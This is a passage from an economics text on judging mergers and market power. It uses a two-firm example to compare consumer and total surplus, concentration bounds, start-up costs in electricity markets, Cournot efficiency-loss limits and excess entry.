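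The argument for relying on past cases would be much stronger if a simple rule, learned from half of a large set of mergers, predicted price changes in the other half better than simulations did. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that simulations beat concentration thresholds and first-round approximations, but neither of those is a rule learned from past price changes. Accurate forecasts of changes without close precedents would most strengthen the case for models. The forecast for the merger of Sweden's only two paracetamol sellers is one such success, while the MillerCoors joint venture is evidence against models that assume firms' conduct will stay the same.

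Some newer work takes only one result from theory and measures everything else directly. *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026) shows that in a standard family of models, consumers gain from a merger exactly when the merging firms' combined revenue rises. A researcher can estimate the change in revenue from company accounts without simulating prices. But the result does not hold for every kind of demand. In the two-brand example, the merger raises combined revenue from 4,800 to 4,950, although consumers pay more for both brands.

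### Predicting only bounds

The economist John Sutton proposed making weaker predictions that hold across many models. An analyst who can't tell whether firms choose prices, choose quantities or collude can look for outcomes that would be impossible in all these cases. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton used two conditions that most reasonable models share: no firm stays in a market where it can't recover its costs, and no profitable opening remains for a new firm.

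Suppose each firm in the example market has to spend 400 to enter. The market can support two firms if they take the price as given, four if they play the Cournot equilibrium, and five if they collude perfectly. Firms can't earn more in total than they do by colluding perfectly, so the market can never support six. The largest firm must therefore have at least a fifth of the sales, however the firms compete.

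If the number of buyers doubles and the entry cost stays at 400, the limit rises from five firms to eleven. But if firms compete through advertising, they may spend more on it in a larger market. If this doubles the entry cost to 800, the limit remains five. Sutton therefore predicted that large markets could become much less concentrated where entry costs are fixed, but not where firms can attract buyers by spending more on advertising or research. A study of 20 food and drink industries in six countries broadly supported this prediction.

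A bound of this kind is easy to test, because a single market clearly outside it counts against the whole class of models. It's much less useful for deciding on a particular merger. With four firms in the example market, the price could be anywhere from 20 if the firms take the price as given to 55.6 if they collude. An authority that wants to predict what will happen when two of the four merge still has to find out how the firms compete.

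## What a forecast can and cannot say about welfare

An authority may accept the forecast that a merger in the example market will raise the price from 50 to 60 and still not know how much harm the merger would do. The harm depends on how buyers react, who ends up paying, and which plants produce. It also depends on whether the authority counts only buyers' gains or firms' gains as well.

### Buyers' surplus and total surplus

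Buyers' surplus, which economists usually call consumer surplus, is the most that buyers would pay minus what they do pay. In the example market, someone would pay almost 100 for the first unit and about 50 for the fiftieth. At a price of 50, the gain per unit falls from nearly 50 to zero and averages 25, so buyers gain 25 × 50 = 1,250. Adding the two firms' combined profit of 1,875 gives a total surplus of 3,125.

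| | Price | Buyers' surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms take the price as given | 33.3 | 2,222 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| Two firms in Nash equilibrium | 50 | 1,250 | 1,875 | 3,125 |
| One owner of both plants | 60 | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

The two firms' market power reduces total surplus by only 6% from its efficient level, but it reduces buyers' surplus by 44%. Of the 972 that buyers lose, the firms collect 764. Nobody gets the other 208, because some people go without an extra unit even though they would pay more for it than it costs to make. An economist who weights every dollar equally may see little reason to intervene, while a consumer group using the same forecast may see a serious problem.

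The two standards can also lead to opposite rulings on a merger. If the merger halves production costs at both plants, the owner charges 55.6, buyers' surplus falls from 1,250 to 988, and profit rises from 1,875 to 2,222. Total surplus rises from 3,125 to 3,210, so an authority that counts everyone's gains would allow the merger, while one that counts only buyers' gains would block it. The price would return to 50 only if production costs fell to zero.

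A percentage loss depends on the baseline. The 208 lost to market power is 6% of total surplus, but 39% of the difference in surplus between the efficient outcome and the outcome with a single owner. If a few buyers valued units they would buy anyway at 10,000 more in total, the same 208 would be only 1.6% of total surplus. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) makes a similar point about traffic, where adding the same amount to everyone's costs can distort the usual efficiency ratio. It proposes measuring gains from a meaningful starting point, such as not traveling. For a merger, the natural starting point is the market without the merger.

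### What buyers would have paid

To forecast a price, an analyst needs to know how buyers respond to prices near it. Buyers' surplus also depends on how much they would buy at much higher prices, which perhaps no firm has ever charged. Suppose each increase of 1 in the price reduced remaining sales by a fiftieth, instead of by one unit. At a price of 50, buyers would still buy 50 units and respond the same way to a small price change, and the two firms would still make 25 units each. But buyers' surplus would be 2,500 instead of 1,250.

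The change in buyers' surplus is much easier to estimate. If the price rises from 50 to 60 and sales fall from 50 units to 40, buyers lose at least 400, because they pay 10 more for each of the 40 units they still buy. They lose at most 500, because nobody loses more than 10 on any of the original 50 units. If demand is linear, the loss is 450. An analyst who can forecast the price and quantity after a merger can therefore estimate the harm to buyers fairly well without knowing what the most eager buyers would pay.

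Without data on demand, an analyst can infer little from an equilibrium about who gains. Condorelli and Szentes (2020), in *Surplus Bounds in Cournot Monopoly and Competition*, worked out every division of surplus that can arise when identical firms with constant marginal cost play a Cournot equilibrium. With many firms, hardly any of the possible surplus is lost, but buyers may get nearly all of it or nearly none, depending on the shape of demand.

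### The same price increase in different markets

The table shows the effect of a price increase from 50 to 60 in three markets. The first is the example market. In the second, buyers need 100 units whatever the price, and importers replace whatever the two large plants hold back. In the third, buyers need 50 units whatever the price, and the two plants make 25 each before and after the increase.

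| | Buyers lose | Sellers gain | Loss in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cut their purchases | 450 | 125 | 325 |
| Importers replace the large plants' output | 1,000 | 675 | 325 |
| The same plants make the same output | 500 | 500 | 0 |

In the second market, most of the sellers' gain goes to the importers, who earn 550 more. The loss arises because the last imported unit costs 60 to produce, while the large plants could make another for 20. In the third market, the price increase only moves money from buyers to sellers.

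Wholesale electricity resembles the second market, because consumption hardly responds to the wholesale price in the short run. The only short-run loss therefore comes from running the wrong plants, according to *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* (Mansur, 2007). Examples are the 45% increase in production costs that Bushnell and colleagues simulated and the waste from small companies' poor bidding in Texas.

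When demand is fixed, a market organizer can in principle reduce waste separately from deciding how money is divided. Lin and colleagues designed a scheme of taxes and subsidies that leads profit-seeking producers to meet demand at the lowest total cost. The organizer can adjust a fixed charge to move money to or from the producers without changing which plants run. At one level of this charge, the taxes cover the subsidies, but the organizer would need to know the producers' costs to find it.

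In subsidized markets, taxpayers may bear a price increase. If insurers in California had been better informed, prices would have risen and taxpayers would have paid most of the increase. Suppose a customer pays 20 a month for health insurance and the government pays the rest. If the price rises from 50 to 60, the customer still pays 20, the insurer gains 10 and taxpayers pay 10 more. An authority that looked only at buyers' surplus would find no harm. Total surplus would not change either, unless raising the extra tax money harmed the rest of the economy.

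Welfare is harder to judge when patients are insured, because what they would pay for treatment may be a poor guide to how much it helps them. Suppose a treatment costs a hospital 50, patients pay a fifth of its price, and the number who want it is 100 minus what each pays. At a price of 50, each patient pays 10 and 90 are treated. If the hospital merges with a rival and raises the price to 150, each patient pays 30 and 70 are treated. The 20 who drop out would have paid between 10 and 30 for a treatment that costs 50, so by the usual calculation the merger raises total surplus by 600.

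That conclusion holds only if those 20 patients valued the treatment correctly and could afford it. Someone might skip a drug that would prevent a heart attack because they underestimate the risk or can't afford 30. The higher price also raises premiums, which may lead some people to drop their insurance.

The hospital willingness-to-pay measure can help forecast a hospital's bargaining power, but it does not measure how much healthier the hospital makes people.

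### Start-up costs in power plants

Estimates of waste in electricity markets can be too high if they ignore the cost of starting a plant. Mansur reports that starting a generating unit typically costs between $100 and $7,000. Suppose the grid needs another 50 megawatts for two hours. A unit that is already running can supply them at $40 per megawatt-hour, or $4,000 in total. A unit that is switched off could supply them at $30 per megawatt-hour, but starting it would cost $2,000, bringing the total to $5,000. Using the running unit therefore saves $1,000, but an analyst who looks only at marginal cost would count it as $1,000 of waste.

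Mansur measured the size of this error in PJM, the mid-Atlantic market where Bushnell and colleagues found high peak prices in 1999. In the summer of 1998, PJM still required producers to offer power at regulated cost. Mansur estimated how each unit's output responded to prices and costs that summer and used the estimates to predict how the units would have run in the summer of 1999 if producers had not gained the right to set their own offers. The estimates captured start-up costs indirectly, because producers had taken them into account in 1998.

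The table shows by how much actual production costs in 1999 exceeded the competitive level.

| | Using actual prices | Using estimated competitive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost only | 13% | 21% |
| Allowing for start-up and similar costs | 3% | 8% |

The first column understates the waste because, at the high actual prices, the model predicts more production, and so higher costs, than a competitive market would have had. Mansur treats the second column as an upper limit. With either set of prices, ignoring start-up costs roughly triples the estimated loss.

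Some waste remained, and its pattern is consistent with the use of market power. The two producers with the most to gain from high prices spent $17 million to $37 million less on production than the model predicted, while the others spent $79 million to $121 million more. However, if producers were already running the wrong plants in 1998, the comparison would not count the same waste in 1999.

Start-up costs also affect estimates of how much firms earn from market power. A 50-megawatt unit that starts every evening at a cost of $2,000 and runs for four hours needs $10 per megawatt-hour above its marginal cost to break even. An analyst who compares the price only with marginal cost would attribute that $10 to market power. In *Start-up Costs and Market Power*, Jha and Leslie (2025) built a competitive benchmark that includes start-up costs and applied it to a market where plants often stop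 and start as rooftop solar output changes. They found that the usual markups over marginal cost overstate what producers earn from market power.

They also found that start-up costs can weaken competition. Solar power pushes some fossil-fuel plants out of the market during the day, and those plants must pay to restart before they can compete in the evening. More solar capacity can therefore make fossil-fuel plants as a group more profitable.

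### How large can the loss be?

An analyst who knows little about firms' costs may still be able to put an upper limit on the surplus lost in equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games*, proved that a Cournot equilibrium always achieves at least two-thirds of the greatest possible total surplus if the demand curve is a straight line, no firm's marginal cost falls as it produces more, and firms have no fixed costs. This result holds for any number of firms, even if their costs differ.

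The worst case combines one low-cost producer with many small, high-cost ones. Suppose demand is the same as in the example market, one firm has a marginal cost of zero, and many tiny firms have a marginal cost of 33.3. In equilibrium, the low-cost firm makes 33.3 units, the tiny firms together make 33.3, and the price is 33.3. Total surplus is 3,333, but it would be 5,000 if the low-cost firm made 100 units. Of the 1,667 lost, 556 comes from low output and 1,111 from using high-cost producers.

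Without the tiny firms, the cheap firm would make 50 units and charge 50, and total surplus would be 3,750. The tiny firms therefore lower the price by a third but reduce total surplus by 417. An authority that judged this market by price alone would wrongly conclude that the tiny firms increase total surplus.

The limit is tighter when firms are identical. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that a market with N such firms loses at most 1/(2N + 1) of the possible surplus if demand is smooth and buyers' willingness to pay falls at a steady or increasing rate as output grows. For two firms, the limit is 20%, compared with an actual loss of 6% in the example market. With constant marginal cost and straight-line demand, the loss is exactly 1/(N + 1)², which is less than 3% for five firms.

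Corchón Díaz (2006), in *Welfare Losses Under Cournot Competition*, argues that such small figures for the loss from market power come largely from assuming identical firms, the case in which the loss is smallest. Fixed costs can also make losses much larger. If the analyst knows neither the fixed cost nor the curvature of demand, the same price, output, marginal cost and number of firms can be consistent with losing almost none or almost all of the potential welfare.

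Other features of real markets reduce the loss. Ritz reports in *On welfare losses due to imperfect competition* that losses are below 5% in many realistic markets when companies reward managers for sales or market share as well as profit. The results also apply when firms sign forward contracts for strategic reasons. In the example market, such contracts reduce the loss from 6.3% to 3.3% with two firms, and from 2.8% to 0.5% with four.

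Tsitsiklis and Xu (2014), in *Efficiency loss in a Cournot oligopoly with convex market demand*, refine the two-thirds limit using a little information about the equilibrium. The analyst takes the lowest marginal cost among the firms and works out how much buyers would take at that price. If r is actual output as a share of that amount, the market achieves at least

3r² − 4r + 2

of the possible surplus. In the example market, marginal cost is 25, buyers would take 75 units at that price, and r is 50/75. The formula gives two-thirds again, although the market really achieves 94%. If r were 0.9, the guarantee would rise to 83%. A worst-case limit can rule out a disaster, but it is usually a poor estimate of the actual loss.

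No such limit holds if the demand curve has a sharp bend. Suppose buyers will pay 100 for each of the first 100 units, but the price falls by 10 for every unit after that. One firm has a marginal cost of zero and the other 100. In one equilibrium, the low-cost firm makes 10 units and the high-cost firm makes 90. The low-cost firm doesn't expand because the price would fall on everything it sells, and the high-cost firm can't do better than break even. Total surplus is 1,000 out of a possible 10,500. In another equilibrium, the low-cost firm makes all 100 units and total surplus is 10,000. The price is 100 in both, so even a correct price forecast can't be used to tell how much surplus is lost.

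*The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* proves that when price rises in a straight line with demand, a single profit-seeking battery owner achieves at least three-quarters of the possible gain from storage, regardless of the other details of demand. In the earlier example with prices of 20 at midday and 80 in the evening, the largest possible saving in generating costs is 900, from moving 30 units. A single owner would move 15 units and save 675, exactly three-quarters of that. Two competing owners would move 20 units between them and save 800. If price instead rises with the square of demand, a single owner may forgo up to about 30% of the possible gain.

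### When too many firms enter

In Cournot's model, each additional firm lowers the price but adds its own fixed costs, so more firms are not necessarily better. The table shows the example market when each firm must spend 400 to enter.

| Firms | Price | Buyers' surplus | Profit after entry costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 556 | 1,267 | 1,822 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,075 | 2,325 |
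| 3 | 40 | 1,800 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 67 | 2,289 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 2,551 | −469 | 2,082 |

Four firms enter because the fourth can earn about 17 after paying the entry cost, but total surplus would be highest with three. The fourth firm makes 16.7 units, but the others cut their combined output by 10, so buyers get only 6.7 more. Buyers gain 422 from the lower price, but the three existing firms lose 550. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect. The new firm gains from the sales it takes from the others, although society already had most of the benefit of those sales.

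Mankiw and Whinston show that too many firms tend to enter a market when identical firms sell the same good, price stays above marginal cost, and each firm produces less as others enter. With straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, for example, seven firms can enter when three would be best, though this excess entry loses only about 8% of the surplus available before entry costs.

A license fee of 50 would keep the fourth firm out of the example market and raise total surplus by 111. It would also raise the price from 33.3 to 40, so an authority that cares only about buyers would oppose it.

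Free entry can also bring in too few firms. One reason is that firms come in whole numbers, which can leave a market one firm short. If a second firm would trigger a price war that drove the price down to marginal cost, it could not recover its entry cost and would stay out, even if society would gain from the lower price. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that the loss can be up to a quarter of the potential surplus. Entry can also be too low if a new firm offers variety that buyers value but do not fully pay for. In the example, the fourth firm would be worth having if its product gave buyers more than 111 in extra benefit. *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*, by Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero, shows that entry can also be insufficient when firms sell the same good but are not identical.

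Welfare also depends on who owns the firms. If the fourth firm's owners gave its rivals' profits just over 3% of the weight they gave its own, the firm would stay out and total surplus would rise. But at a weight of 30%, the third firm would stay out as well, and total surplus would fall. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) find that when the same investors own shares in several potential competitors, more overlap usually harms welfare, because it reduces entry and weakens competition between the firms that do enter.

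Measuring the waste from entry in a real market requires estimates of both costs and benefits. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and advertising revenue change with the number of stations. It infers the stations' costs by assuming that stations enter until another would be unprofitable. A mistake about how firms decide to enter would therefore distort the estimate of waste as well as the forecast.

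### When one problem offsets another

Mankiw and Whinston asked how many firms would be best if the government could control entry but not how firms compete afterwards. Economists call this a second-best problem, in which the government looks for the best policy available when it cannot correct every fault in a market. Correcting one fault can then make things worse.

Pollution is a standard case. Suppose each unit in the example market causes 40 of harm to people who neither buy nor sell it. The table shows total surplus minus this harm, with and without a tax of 40 per unit, and leaves out entry costs.

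| | No tax | Tax of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms take the price as given | 667 | 1,200 |
| Two firms in Nash equilibrium | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| One owner of both plants | 1,200 | 1,008 |

Without a tax, a merger of the two firms raises the total from 1,125 to 1,200, because market power happens to cut output to the level that is best once pollution is counted. Stronger competition would reduce the total to 667. Under a single owner, a tax equal to the pollution's harm would cut output too far.

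This is a weak argument for allowing polluters to merge. A tax combined with price-taking firms also achieves 1,200, and it raises 1,600, which the government could use to compensate the people harmed by the pollution. A single untaxed owner keeps a profit of 2,000, and those people get nothing. But an analyst who knows that the government will not introduce a tax has to include the pollution when judging the merger.

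### What the price leaves out

Short-run models usually hold the product fixed. If a regulator caps the price at 50 and the firms respond by cutting quality, making each unit worth 10 less to buyers, sales fall to 40 units and buyers' surplus falls to 800. Buyers are as badly off as if the price had risen to 60, although a forecast of the price alone would show no change.

The models also tend to assume that plants already exist. Suppose building a plant costs 1,300. If a regulator forced its owner to sell at marginal cost, a single plant would make 50 units and earn 1,250, so nobody would build it. An owner free to choose the price would earn 1,667 and build the plant, and total surplus would be 922 after construction costs. A price equal to marginal cost is efficient for a plant that already exists, but may not cover the cost of building a new one.

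A lower price for an existing medicine helps the people who need it now, but it may also reduce the money companies expect to earn from developing new ones. A model of this year's negotiations cannot show how many future medicines a price cut would prevent, or how useful they would be.

Average prices can also fail to reflect changes in access to care. After the merger in Santa Cruz, for example, patients faced higher prices and had one fewer hospital to choose from. Total surplus can be misleading about access because it measures benefit by what people would pay. If one patient would pay 90 for a treatment and a sicker but poorer patient could pay only 10, treating the first is counted as nine times the benefit.

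### Using a forecast without approving the outcome

A regulator may use a forecast that generators will hold back power to justify changing the market rules. The regulator has to make some decision, and without a forecast it would rest on a guess about prices that nobody could check. A forecast also helps distinguish disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about whose gains matter, especially if it lists the effects on buyers, firms and taxpayers separately.

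An authority can use a price model to judge a benefit that the model leaves out. Suppose the two firms in the example argue that their merger will improve the product at no extra cost. The authority cannot use the model to predict whether that will happen, but it can calculate how large the improvement would need to be to offset the merger's harm. The merged firm would charge more for a better product, so buyers would be as well off as before only if the improvement were worth 25 per unit to them. Total surplus would return to its pre-merger level if the improvement were worth about 5.6 per unit. The authority can then ask engineers, doctors or customers whether an improvement of that size is believable.
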